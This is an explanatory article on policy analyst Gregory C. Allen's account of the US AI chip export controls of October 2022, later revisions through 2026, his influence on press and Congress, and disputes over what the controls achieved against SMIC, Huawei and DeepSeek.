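# Gregory C. Allen's influence on US AI chip export controls, and the criticisms of his work

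## The October 2022 chip controls and Allen's account of them

Gregory C. Allen is an American policy analyst who works on artificial intelligence, semiconductors and defence technology. His best-known report explains the export controls that the United States announced on 7 October 2022 to restrict China's access to advanced AI chips and the means of making them. Export controls forbid companies to sell certain goods, software or know-how abroad, or require them to get a government licence first. Allen published the report within days of the announcement, and it became a standard account of what the US government was trying to do. Debate about his work concerns how much such controls achieve, whether he is too hawkish, and how much weight he gives to cooperation with China.

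### Allen's career

Allen worked in space and defence before he worked on chips. He holds a joint degree in public policy and business from Harvard, and he ran market analysis and competitive strategy at the rocket company Blue Origin. He also wrote a study of AI and national security for IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, according to CNAS's *Gregory C. Allen*, a think-tank profile. He then became director of strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. There he oversaw the department's AI strategy and led frequent talks with foreign governments and militaries, including China's, according to USCC's *Gregory C. Allen*, a witness biography from the commission that advises Congress on China.

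In 2022 he moved to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a large Washington research institute, where he led a project on AI governance and then became founding director of the Wadhwani AI Center. He left in April 2026, announcing his departure in CSIS's *The Next Chapter of the AI Policy Podcast*. He now runs Decision Tree Research and hosts The AI Power Podcast. SEMICON Taiwan's *Mr. Gregory Allen*, a speaker biography from a 2026 industry event, describes Decision Tree Research as an independent firm that studies the geopolitics of strategic technologies. The Commerce Department issued the October 2022 controls, and these biographies list no role for him in drafting them. He wrote about the controls as an outside analyst who had recently worked in government.

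### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces US export controls. It keeps a list of controlled items and the destinations for which each one requires a licence. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the formal text of the October controls, added high-performance AI chips, and computers containing them, to that list for China.

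The effect of a licence requirement depends on how officials treat the applications. BIS announced a "presumption of denial", meaning it would refuse applications unless there was a special reason to approve them. It made an exception for chipmaking items bound for American or allied companies' factories in China, which it would judge case by case. Allen summarised the policy on AI chips as legally a licence requirement but in practice a ban.

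BIS also restricts sales to particular customers through its Entity List. The list names foreign organisations that officials have reasonable cause to link to activities contrary to US security or foreign policy, and exporters need a licence to sell them controlled goods. In October 2022 BIS tightened the terms for 28 Chinese organisations already on the list, including the National University of Defense Technology, several national supercomputing centres, the chip designer Phytium and the surveillance-technology firms SenseTime and Megvii.

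Both tools would have limited reach without the foreign direct product rule. Factories in Taiwan and South Korea make most of the world's advanced chips, and a domestic control would miss what they sell to China. Under the rule, a chip made anywhere falls under US controls if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose major equipment is such a product. So if a Beijing company designs a powerful AI chip and has a Taiwanese factory make it on American machines, the finished chip needs a US licence before it can go to China. BIS had applied the rule to Huawei in 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). In October 2022, BIS wrote new versions for advanced chips bound for China, for Chinese supercomputers, and for the 28 listed organisations.

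The official case for the controls rested on China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which aims to remove the barriers between commercial and military research. If the army can draw on any company's technology, a seller cannot know where a chip will end up. Kendler (2022), in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, told exporters that AI could speed up military decisions and support surveillance that abuses human rights. She also said that for basic technologies such as advanced chips, the United States would stop aiming for a relative advantage and try to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

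### The chip threshold and the A100

The October 2022 controls covered a chip if it met two conditions. The first was a processing score of at least 4,800. BIS calculated the score by multiplying the length in bits of the numbers a chip works on by the trillions of operations it can perform each second at that length. A chip reaches 4,800 if it performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The second condition was that the chip could exchange data with other chips, excluding ordinary memory, at 600 gigabytes per second or more, summed over all connections in both directions.

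Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training large AI models, shows how this worked. Its data sheet lists a speed of 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits (NVIDIA, 2021). That comes to 16 × 312 = 4,992, about 4 per cent over the limit. Nvidia also advertised 624 trillion for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips over zeros, but BIS counted only the ordinary figure. The A100 exchanges data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the limit for that speed.

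Nvidia disclosed the first restrictions some weeks before the full rule. Converge Digest reported that they covered the A100, the forthcoming H100 and any future chip above thresholds "roughly equivalent to the A100". The restrictions put about $400 million of Nvidia's expected sales to China for the quarter at risk.

Allen explained that BIS included the second condition, on link speed, to spare a large consumer market. Fast links matter when thousands of chips work together in a data centre, but much less when a chip works alone in a games console. The condition also created a loophole, because the controls did not cover a chip that fell short on either measure. Nvidia soon offered China the A800, a version of the A100 with its link speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second.

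### The argument of "Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI"

Allen opened CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* with the best case he knew against the policy. In September 2022, the public knew only that Nvidia and its American rival AMD could no longer sell their top AI chips to China. Many observers thought this would backfire. They reasoned that Chinese chip designers could not win customers at home because their products were slower than Nvidia's, and could not catch up because they had too few customers. If Nvidia were removed, its revenue would go to them. Chinese data centres would suffer for a while, but the country's chip industry would end up stronger.

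Allen accepted the reasoning and strengthened it. Nvidia had 95 per cent of AI chip sales in China, by one brokerage's estimate, and he attributed much of that to CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. A customer who leaves Nvidia must pay heavily to solve problems that CUDA has already solved. A ban on sales would give every Chinese AI company a reason to share that cost and build a rival system, which might later compete with Nvidia around the world.

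Allen thought the critics had seen only part of the policy. A ban on chip sales would make no sense by itself, but on 7 October the administration announced the other steps. Allen described the whole policy as four restrictions, each applied at a chokepoint, which is a step in the supply chain that so few suppliers can perform that whoever controls them can cut others off. Each restriction blocks a way around the one before it.

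Allen began with the AI chips, explaining that the ban covered all of China because earlier attempts to deny chips only to its military had failed. He cited the National University of Defense Technology. In 2015 the Obama administration blocked Intel from selling it high-end processors, but the university got them through shell companies and kept building leading supercomputers with them. Even under a countrywide ban, China could still try to design its own chips.

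The second restriction falls on those designers. Modern chips have tens of billions of transistors, and three companies with most of their staff in the United States dominate the software used to design them. Chinese firms might use pirated copies or copies bought before the ban, but they would still need a factory to make the chips. The foreign direct product rule bars factories anywhere from making high-end AI chips for Chinese designers without a US licence, and a factory that broke the rule would risk losing its supply of American machines. Allen wrote that for the 28 organisations on the Entity List, the block covered all chips.

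Allen describes this step as "choking off" access to design software, which is a little broader than what the measure did. Most of the effect came from the control on manufacturing. BIS did not impose a general licence requirement for selling design software to China until May 2025, and it withdrew the requirement in July after Beijing agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American firms, as the Congressional Research Service recounts.

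That leaves a Chinese designer with Chinese factories, and the third restriction is there to keep those factories behind. It covers American chipmaking equipment for three kinds of product:

- logic chips, which do the calculating, at the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or better (a smaller number means a more advanced process);
- DRAM, a computer's short-term memory, at 18 nanometres or better;
- NAND, its long-term storage, with 128 layers or more.

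Intel began mass production at 14 nanometres in 2014, years before SMIC, China's most advanced maker of logic chips. Factories in China that had already passed these thresholds lost access to a much wider range of American tools, including older ones, and Americans could no longer service their machines without a licence. Allen considered the loss of service especially serious because chipmaking machines need constant attention from the supplier's engineers. He concluded that the US government had given up its old aim of staying two generations ahead of China and now wanted to push Chinese factories below the level they had already reached.

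China's remaining option would be to build the machines itself, so the fourth restriction covers American components for Chinese chipmaking equipment. Allen considered these components the most durable US advantage, because without them Chinese equipment makers would have to reproduce some seventy years of American work.

This is a good answer to the September objection only if Chinese factories can't make adequate AI chips with machines they already own or can get elsewhere. If they can, the lost Nvidia revenue goes to Chinese rivals, as the critics feared. Allen saw part of this danger, noting that China had been buying equipment far faster than its market required and that nobody yet knew how useful the stockpile would be. That question became pressing with Huawei's 2023 phone.

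Allen drew three conclusions about the administration's thinking. First, it believed that China would go to extraordinary lengths to evade controls and end its dependence on American chips, so half measures would fail. Second, it was using its power aggressively but against a limited set of targets, to preserve American leverage for the long run, whereas the controls on Russia earlier that year were meant to damage the country's economy broadly. Third, it took seriously the claims about AI's importance for national security. On this last point, Allen expected officials to hold the chip threshold constant, so that China would fall further behind each year as the chips available elsewhere improved.

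These are inferences from the design of the rules, and so is the report's most quoted phrase, which describes a policy of "strangling with an intent to kill". Allen often worded his interpretation as if the administration were speaking, as with "enough is enough". Kendler, speaking for the government that same month, said the controls were scoped narrowly to affect commerce as little as possible. The two descriptions are closer than they sound, because the threshold caught only a small part of the chip market but the measures could well have shut down SMIC's most advanced production line. Still, Allen deduced the aim of shutting down that line from the likely effects. BIS said its aim was to limit China's ability to obtain and make advanced chips for uses contrary to US interests.

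Allen called the policy an "astutely targeted step forward" for American security and technology leadership, but listed six gaps he thought the government should close. The CSIS report discloses support from Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy. CSIS takes no policy positions, so the views in the report are Allen's.

### The rules from 2023 to 2026

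BIS has rewritten the controls repeatedly since Allen's report, for the most part tightening them, with some large exceptions in 2025 and 2026.

- October 2023: In BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the bureau replaced the 2022 threshold, and the link-speed condition went. A chip now needed a licence if its processing score alone reached 4,800, or if it reached 1,600 and the chip packed enough performance into its area, according to Export Compliance Daily. Somewhat weaker chips fell into a second controlled band. The change caught the A800, and Nvidia responded with another chip for China, the H20.

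- December 2024: BIS restricted sales to all of China of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on. It also extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment and added 140 organisations to the Entity List.

- January 2025: In its last days the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for the whole world. It exempted 18 partner countries, capped the computing power that most others could buy, and kept the presumption of denial for China, Russia and North Korea. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Most of it nevertheless stayed on the books until November 2026, according to a law firm's client alert, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

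- April to August 2025: Nvidia disclosed in April that it would need a licence to sell the H20, as Fortune (2025) reported. By August BIS had approved sales to China, on terms that gave the US government 15 per cent of the proceeds.

- December 2025: President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a considerably stronger chip, in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the government, according to JD Supra.

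- January 2026: With BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the bureau put that decision into effect. Exports to China of chips with a processing score below 21,000, more than four times the original limit, moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, provided that their memory speed also stayed under a set limit. An exporter must show that American customers will not have to wait, send China no more than half the volume it ships at home, and have a US laboratory test the chips. Chinese companies buying for use outside China still face a presumption of denial.

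- November 2026: BIS turned to Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad instead of importing chips. The new rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips, anywhere in the world, to a data centre that the seller knows will provide more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. That is the equivalent of roughly 2,400 A100s. BIS also added licence requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion, with an exclusion for qualifying American buyers. In its announcement, BIS (2026) credited the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

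## How Allen's account reached the press, Congress and later rules

Some of these later changes closed gaps that Allen had pointed out in October 2022, but that does not show that he caused the changes. The evidence that he shaped how people understood the controls is much stronger than the evidence that he shaped the controls themselves.

### How the scheme and the phrase spread

Allen's colleagues at CSIS adopted his four-part scheme early. *A Seismic Shift*, their CSIS paper on what the controls meant for companies and allies, credits him with identifying the rules' "four broad objectives" and lists them in his order. It uses calmer language, with "limit" and "stifle" where he had written "strangle". It also describes his last restriction as covering American-made chips for chipmaking equipment, while he had described it as covering American components for that equipment in general.

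Allen took the scheme to a general audience himself in *The Only Way the U.S. Can Win the Tech War with China* (2022), an article for TIME magazine. He compared China's advanced chip factories to airlines cut off from Boeing and Airbus, and wrote that, for those factories, losing American machines, spare parts and advice was "the equivalent of a technological death sentence".

But much of the article is a warning to Washington. In 1946 Britain sold the Soviet Union 25 Rolls-Royce Nene jet engines, with a licence to make more, on a promise that they would power only civilian aircraft. Soviet engineers copied the engine and built the MiG-15 fighter around it, which inflicted heavy losses on American aircraft in Korea. Allen's point was that the October controls were unilateral. He considered the immediate damage to China all but certain. But if allied companies learned to supply what American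 ones no longer could, he thought the long-term result might be disastrous for the United States.

The report's harshest phrase also appeared in an essay published in November 2022 by Sidecar, New Left Review's blog. The essay opened with the claim that a world war had been declared on 7 October. The essayist quoted Allen's list of chokepoints and his sentence about "strangling with an intent to kill", and called the phrase "a decent characterisation" of American objectives. Used that way, the phrase reads as Washington's own statement of its aims, but it was only Allen's inference.

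The essay also cites Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, as a "somewhat more sober" voice. Miller likened the controls to throwing sand in the gears, and Martin Wolf of the Financial Times called them an act of economic warfare. The essayist would probably have reached the same conclusion without Allen. Closer attention to Allen's report would have helped the essayist describe the scope of the controls. The essay implies that factories in China would need special licences for the chips in ordinary phones and cars, whereas Allen had said that the chip threshold affected a relatively small part of the market.

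Alex W. Palmer's July 2023 article in the New York Times Magazine, "'An Act of War': Inside America's Silicon Blockade Against China", brought Allen's reading to another large audience. Allen told Palmer that beyond halting China's progress, "we are going to actively reverse their current state of the art", in a passage reproduced by MR Online, a left-wing website. The headline quotes C.J. Muse, a semiconductor analyst at Evercore, rather than Allen. Muse said that five years earlier he would have called such rules an act of war. The World Socialist Web Site (2023) quoted both men and attributed each remark correctly, but it too used the article against the administration, citing it as proof that officials had lied about their aims.

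Palmer described the rules as 139 pages of bureaucratic jargon that amounted to a declaration of economic war. Allen had opened his TIME article with the same page count and a similar contrast between a long bureaucratic document and a turning point in history. Palmer may have borrowed the idea from Allen, or they may each have drawn it from the document independently.

Journalists also cited Allen to question the official line. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, described the controls as "a small yard and high fence", meaning strict limits on a few technologies that matter for security. *Tighter export controls on computer chips escalate the U.S. rivalry with China* (Henshall, TIME, October 2023) contrasted this with Allen's argument that the controls marked a new era in relations between the two countries because they affected every Chinese industry and aimed to stop China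 from ever matching American capabilities. NPR (2024) turned to him for "an American perspective" a day after its listeners heard from a Chinese company on the Entity List.

Others besides Allen used strong language about the controls. *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China*, a forum post for readers worried about catastrophic risks, remarked on how dramatic the commentary was, citing Allen's "choke off" and a Reuters report that the rules were an attempt to "hobble" China's chip industry.

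Allen later described the controls in milder terms. The Wire China, a magazine on Chinese business, interviewed him in December 2023 and introduced him as one of Washington's most influential analysts of the chip controls. He told the magazine that the October 2022 controls were in one sense narrow, affecting perhaps a percentage point of global chip sales, and that his title had referred to "the future of AI", not to crushing China at once. In *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls*, a CSIS essay written before the 2024 election, he wrote that the policy "in some cases" aims to degrade China's capabilities. These statements fit the text of the rules better than "intent to kill" does, but other writers had already adopted that phrase.

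### Congress and the BIS budget

In April 2023 Allen testified on the new controls before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Congress's advisory body on China. In *China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies*, Allen (2023) presented the controls as "a unified theory of pressure" and added a fifth element to his scheme: stopping China from replacing American technology with help from America's allies. His main recommendation concerned enforcement. Chipmaking machines are fairly easy to track because they are large and need constant service, but chips are easy to smuggle, and BIS was poorly equipped to catch smugglers.

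The commission heard 67 witnesses that year, according to Morgan Lewis' *US-China Economic and Security Review Commission Releases Annual Report for 2023* (2023). Its annual report that November urged Congress to order a review of the chip controls and seek a public database of companies tied to China's military. It also suggested exploring a single export licensing system, as Export Compliance Daily's *Congressional Panel Calls for Assessment of Chip Controls, Single Export Licensing System* (2023) reported. Those proposals overlap with Allen's concern about enforcement, but they do not include the budget increase he had asked for.

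Allen returned to Congress in April 2025 for a House science subcommittee hearing on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. According to Export Compliance Daily's *US Should Make Better Use of Chip Export Control Authorities* (2025), he said that the government already had the legal powers it needed, but criticized how officials used them, including the time they gave China to adjust before new rules came in. In December he addressed the wider contest over AI before a Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee, in *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Allen, 2025).

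The best evidence that anyone in Congress used Allen's work concerns the BIS budget. His October 2022 report had named the budget, "perhaps most importantly," as the gap to close. In November, he and two CSIS colleagues, Emily Benson and William Reinsch, published a study of the bureau's computers, *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security*. Current and former staff told them that the main databases for spotting suspicious trade crashed routinely, and that analysts did most of their work with Google searches and Microsoft Excel. Axios (2022), which received the study first, reported these complaints and the call for more money.

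Allen gave the commission a price the following spring:

- $25 million a year for five years for better technology and the staff to run it;
- $18.4 million a year for 48 more enforcement positions;
- $1.2 million a year for secure office space.

The total comes to $44.6 million a year. The first item creates a need for the second, because better software would identify more suspected front companies, and Allen said that BIS already had more candidates for inspection than its staff could handle. As an example of what modern data tools could catch, he described a supposed tractor manufacturer that shared a phone number with a company that supplied engines to the Russian military.

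Two years after the CSIS study, the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, under Senator Richard Blumenthal, checked its findings for their report *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024). The staff asked BIS to demonstrate its systems in person and found that all the problems reported in 2022 remained. The core systems dated from 2006. Licensing officers could search for only one organisation at a time, and in some fields typing "Inc." instead of "Incorporated" could hide a match. To get a complete answer, several analysts would run overlapping searches and merge their spreadsheets.

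The staff also put the bureau's budget at $191 million, less than the price of two fighter jets and essentially flat since 2010 after inflation. Annual licence applications had meanwhile doubled, from about 20,000 in 2012 to more than 40,000 in 2023. BIS had 11 export control officers abroad, in nine countries, to check that goods had reached their declared destinations.

BIS officials told the Senate staff that new computer systems would cost $25 million a year for four years. Allen had proposed the same annual amount for five years. The two figures may not be independent, which weakens the match as support for Allen's estimate. He based the estimate on similar projects at other agencies, but he and his colleagues had also interviewed BIS staff, and the officials may have known the CSIS figure.

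Senate investigators took a finding from Allen and his co-authors, tested it and used it to recommend more money for BIS. But Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo also publicly asked Congress to fund the bureau properly in December 2023, and the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, urged legislators to grant the administration's full budget request. Not every congressional critic of BIS relied on Allen. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's review of the bureau drew extensively on Stephen Coonen, a former export control official at the Pentagon, according to WTTL's *McCaul Report Calls for Export Control Reform* (2023).

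### Six gaps and what the government did

Allen's October 2022 report listed six gaps. The table sets each one beside later government action.

| Gap Allen named in October 2022 | Later government action |
|---|---|
| Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries could buy chips abroad and smuggle them into China. | October 2023: BIS required licences for sales of controlled AI chips to companies with headquarters in China, even for use in most other countries. November 2026: BIS's rule on rented computing power, in effect from 19 November, required licences for advanced chips going to data centres that the seller knows will supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. |
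| BIS added firms to the Entity List too slowly. Cambricon, a leading AI chip designer, was missing. | December 2022: BIS added Cambricon. December 2024: it added 140 organisations. September 2025: it extended the list to companies at least half owned by listed ones, then suspended the extension in November for a year. |
| China might gain leverage through older-generation chips. | December 2024: the US Trade Representative opened an investigation into China's older chips. January 2025: the US tariff on Chinese semiconductors rose from 25 to 50 per cent. |
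| DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, might be funding open-source technology that helped China avoid the controls. | No response established. Allen himself said that public descriptions of the programmes were too thin for a firm judgement. |
| The controls were unilateral. | July and September 2023: Japanese and then Dutch restrictions on chipmaking equipment took effect. October 2023: BIS tightened its own rules on Dutch equipment with American content. |
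| BIS lacked money, staff and help from the intelligence agencies. | December 2024: Senate staff found the budget essentially flat since 2010 after inflation, and the computer problems unsolved. |

The Wire China (2025) reported that the September 2025 change covered more than 20,000 additional companies and that Beijing reacted furiously.

The government acted on at least four of the six points, but officials were already working on some of them. *A Seismic Shift*, by Allen's colleagues, notes that the government had held inconclusive talks with allies earlier in 2022. When it announced the rules, the government also admitted that unilateral controls would lose their effect over time, so Allen was telling officials to finish something they had started. BIS also changed its procedures on 7 October itself to move uncooperative firms onto the Entity List faster. Allen discussed that change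 in his report and told readers not to be surprised if Cambricon soon joined the list. Cambricon was added about ten weeks later, but Allen's accurate forecast isn't evidence that he persuaded anyone.

The control on foreign subsidiaries is the rule whose content Allen is most likely to have influenced. CSIS published his complaint that no American export control applied specifically to a company's country of ownership. A year later, BIS adopted one based on where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered. The rule closely matches his complaint, but a trade lawyer or a chip smuggler could have noticed the same gap, so the match alone doesn't show that BIS learned of it from Allen. The rule also depended on enforcement, and 11 officers abroad could not inspect many data centres.

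Of Allen's recommendations, the one on the budget can be traced most clearly from his work into a congressional document, but the money had not arrived when the Senate staff reported. In July 2025 a former senior BIS agent told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that the bureau's investigators were still short of resources. He said some lawmakers might imagine the agents "driving a Ferrari", but at times it felt more like a Pinto.

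### Did Allen influence the policy itself?

Allen's report can't have caused the October 2022 controls, because BIS announced them on 7 October and the report came out on 11 October. He might have offered advice in private before then, but the report isn't evidence that he did.

CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, had already argued in 2021 that the United States and its allies should keep China dependent on them for advanced chips. It identified chipmaking equipment, design software and other inputs as chokepoints that made this possible. In *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future*, former officials credit much of the later chip strategy to the bureaucratic skill and determination of Tarun Chhabra, who worked on technology at Biden's National Security Council. The article also describes a group of scholars who entered government and quickly saw their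 ideas become policy. Their work in government is a more direct route to the 2022 rules than anything Allen published after them.

The boldest claim for Allen's influence appears in his speaker biography for SEMICON Taiwan, which attributes to The Economist a description of his work as "very much at the center of the formulation of current U.S. policy". The biography applies this phrase to two reports, "Choking off" (2022) and a 2024 report on allied controls. It gives no date or title for the article, so it is unclear whether The Economist was describing the reports, Allen or CSIS. I would expect such a phrase to describe a person or an institution, since reports don't usually formulate policy. Even if it does describe the reports, it could not mean that the 2022 report helped to formulate the 2022 controls.

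Allen had access to officials. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS under Biden, sat for a public interview with him at CSIS, where the host said that no one there had followed the administration's work more closely than Allen. Such access gives an analyst chances to make a case, but showing that the case changed a rule would require an official's account, a draft that changed after a meeting, or a provision too unusual to have come from anyone else. None of the examples here has that support. Officials seldom credit think tanks in regulations, so the lack of a citation is only weak evidence against his influence.

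Officials' actions after 2024 suggest that any influence Allen had on the policy was limited. In a 2023 interview with The Wire China, he said that few Republican leaders wanted looser technology controls on China. But by June 2026, *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) described a Trump administration that had sought a technology détente after Beijing restricted rare-earth exports. The week after Allen testified to the Senate subcommittee on 2 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China.

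## Huawei's phone, DeepSeek and the dispute over what the controls achieved

The critics discussed here object to the export controls rather than to Allen himself, so the charge that he overstates what controls achieve has to rest on his own predictions. In his October 2022 report for CSIS, he described what he thought the government wanted, which was to put SMIC's 14-nanometre production line and the most advanced factories of YMTC, China's leading maker of flash memory, out of business. If those factories survived, the government failed, but Allen may still have read its intentions correctly. He also made his own forecasts, calling the equipment restrictions "a devastating blow" for makers of advanced chips in China and saying Chinese companies would find them "especially difficult" to evade.

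### Huawei's phone and the spare-parts assumption

On 29 August 2023, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China, Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro phone. SMIC had made the phone's main processor at 7 nanometres, although the controls were meant to push Chinese factories back to a much less advanced level.

The policy was based on the assumption that SMIC's factories could not run for long without American spare parts and servicing. Allen had shared this assumption, writing in 2022 that the factories might have to slow or halt production. In his December 2023 interview with The Wire China, he said that SMIC had kept its factory running and improved its technology, which "really challenged the assumption". Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, had restated his confidence in the assumption weeks earlier.

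In his 2023 CSIS report on the phone, *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, Allen explained what had gone wrong. Most machines that make 14-nanometre chips can also make 7-nanometre ones, and industry sources told him that factories sometimes reuse more than 90 per cent of them. Yet when the Trump administration put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, it applied a presumption of denial only to licences for items "uniquely required" for chips at 10 nanometres or below. Few machines fit that description apart from extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography tools, which print the finest patterns and are made only by the Dutch company ASML. Between November 2020 and April 2021, the Commerce Department approved licences worth nearly $42 billion for SMIC's suppliers. By October 2022, SMIC mostly needed practice with the machines it already had.

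SMIC had also stockpiled machines and perhaps spare parts, and Allen's sources said it used shell companies to buy more. Suppliers in Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan remained largely free to sell to it until mid-2023. According to a Financial Times count that Allen cites, China's imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5.0 billion in the same months of 2023.

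The 2023 report also shows that the 2022 one was mistaken about SMIC. In 2022 Allen wrote that SMIC had reached mass production at 14 nanometres only that year. A year later he dated its commercial 14-nanometre production to 2019, and wrote that it was selling 7-nanometre chips, for mining cryptocurrency, by July 2022 at the latest, three months before he predicted the devastating blow. His underestimate of SMIC's progress matters more to the charge of overstatement than his talk of strangling does.

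His forecast was more accurate for YMTC, at least for a time. The company abandoned plans for a 232-layer memory chip, but it faced a much stricter rule than SMIC did, because BIS put it on the Entity List in December 2022 with a presumption of denial for everything under US jurisdiction. By autumn 2023, the press reported that YMTC was preparing to restart advanced production with subsidies, stockpiled American machines, and Dutch, Japanese and improved Chinese equipment. In his December 2025 Senate testimony, Allen still listed flash memory among the fields where controls had reversed Chinese progress, but he wasn't sure the setback would last.

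After the phone's release, Allen may have overcorrected and overestimated SMIC. In a 2023 report, he predicted that the company would probably soon be able to process 35,000 silicon wafers a month at 7 nanometres. Raimondo said there was "no evidence" that China could make such chips at scale, according to CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China's Domestically Produced High-End Chip*. Huawei's next flagship, the Pura 70, also had a 7-nanometre SMIC processor, according to a teardown reported by Fortune (2024). But in March 2025 Allen put SMIC's 7-nanometre output at only 20,000 wafers a month and blamed a shortage of American tools for etching, deposition and inspection. In December he told the Senate that SMIC had been stuck at 7 nanometres for years. The controls did not push SMIC backwards as he had expected, but they do seem to have slowed its expansion, and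 the ban on EUV tools has made it much harder for the company to produce more advanced chips.

The episode changed his advice. He told The Wire China that a country could consistently sell China almost everything, and use the profits to stay ahead, or sell it almost nothing. But threatening China's progress again and again without denying it the tools was "the worst of all possible worlds", because the threats drove China to replace American suppliers while the sales helped it do so. He thought the October 2022 controls had largely done this, and the first Trump administration's controls even more so.

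### Nvidia's workaround and DeepSeek

The first limits on AI chips failed for a different reason, because they did not cover fast chips with slower links. Officials expected Chinese customers to fall back on Nvidia's V100, from 2017, and assumed Nvidia would need years to design a new chip for China. Allen reported these expectations from government sources in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, the March 2025 report that also gave the SMIC figures.

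Nvidia's chips contain small electrical fuses that let the company switch off defective parts after manufacture. It blew fuses on A100s to slow their links to other chips, left their processing speed unchanged, and sold them as A800s. The H800, a version of the newer H100, took only minor re-engineering. Former officials told Allen that the administration understood the problem by December 2022, but BIS did not close the gap until October 2023. Nvidia's sales to China in the twelve months before that exceeded $9 billion, although that figure includes chips with little use in AI.

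Allen had not foreseen this either. The loophole was not among the six gaps he asked the government to close.

The consequences became widely known in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model broadly comparable to the best American ones of mid-2024. Nvidia lost more than $600 billion of its market value in a day. In its paper on V3, a model released a month before R1, DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million hours of computing on H800s. At $2 an hour that comes to $5.576 million, which covers only the final training run and not the experiments before it.

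DeepSeek had far more hardware than that sum suggests. Its parent, a hedge fund called High-Flyer, had bought more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before the controls. SemiAnalysis, a chip consultancy that Allen cites, estimated from anonymous sources that the two companies also had about 50,000 newer chips:

- 30,000 H20s, Nvidia's later and weaker chip for China;
- 10,000 H800s;
- 10,000 H100s, which no one could legally sell to China.

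Some Chinese media reported that DeepSeek trained R1 on H100s, and the company would have good reason to hide it. But the analyst Ben Thompson pointed out that many of DeepSeek's engineering tricks make most sense on chips with slow links between them. This supports the company's account of how it trained V3.

Allen concluded that DeepSeek's success largely reflected the flawed first package of controls. Angela Zhang, a law professor, argued instead that by limiting China's access to chips the United States had "inadvertently spurred its innovation". Allen granted that the restrictions had steered DeepSeek towards efficiencies suited to the H800, but replied that every leading AI company was already seeking efficiency, and that nobody could say how much further DeepSeek would have got with better chips. He added that Nvidia could sell every chip it made, so any chip kept from China went to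 another customer, usually an American one. This last reply is the most persuasive because it doesn't depend on guessing what DeepSeek would have done, though it holds only while chips are scarce.

A 2024 statement by DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, supports Allen's argument. Liang said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He might have been making excuses, but his complaint contradicts the claim in Chinese state media that the controls had failed.

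By then Allen was claiming much less for the controls than he had in 2022. He wrote that they could "at best slow and disrupt" chip smuggling and Huawei's efforts to replace Nvidia. He thought even very aggressive controls could not give the United States a lead of more than a year or two.

### China's chips by late 2026

In the same report, Allen warned that Huawei was closer to mass production than most people realised. Government officials told him that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made more than two million AI processors for Huawei's shell companies. Each of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips combines two of these processors, and about a quarter fail in assembly, which would leave roughly 750,000 working chips. Huawei had also had time to stockpile high-bandwidth memory, because the American plan to restrict it leaked in August 2024 but did not take effect until December. Allen complained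 that the government had in effect given up the advantage of surprise.

SMIC had acquired unused American tools from other Chinese companies and was aiming for 50,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres by the end of 2025. Each wafer holds about 80 Ascend processors, but only 20 per cent of them were fully functional. If SMIC used all of that capacity for Ascend processors, it could produce 800,000 fully functional ones a month, enough for 400,000 Ascend 910Cs before assembly losses. Allen thought SMIC was unlikely to do this, but he expected China to have millions of Ascend chips within a year or two.

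That may turn out right as a count of chips, but it is a poor guide to computing power. In *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of studies, the AI hardware research group Epoch AI estimated in September that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI also found that Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, delivers about half the performance of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Memory is now the main constraint. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) had already identified it as the bottleneck, and Epoch AI thinks that without foreign supplies Huawei's output could fall to about 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028. Allen had recognised that Ascends were much weaker than Nvidia's chips, and thought that Huawei probably had enough memory for the processors from TSMC, but he did not examine whether China could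 make enough memory once the stockpile ran out.

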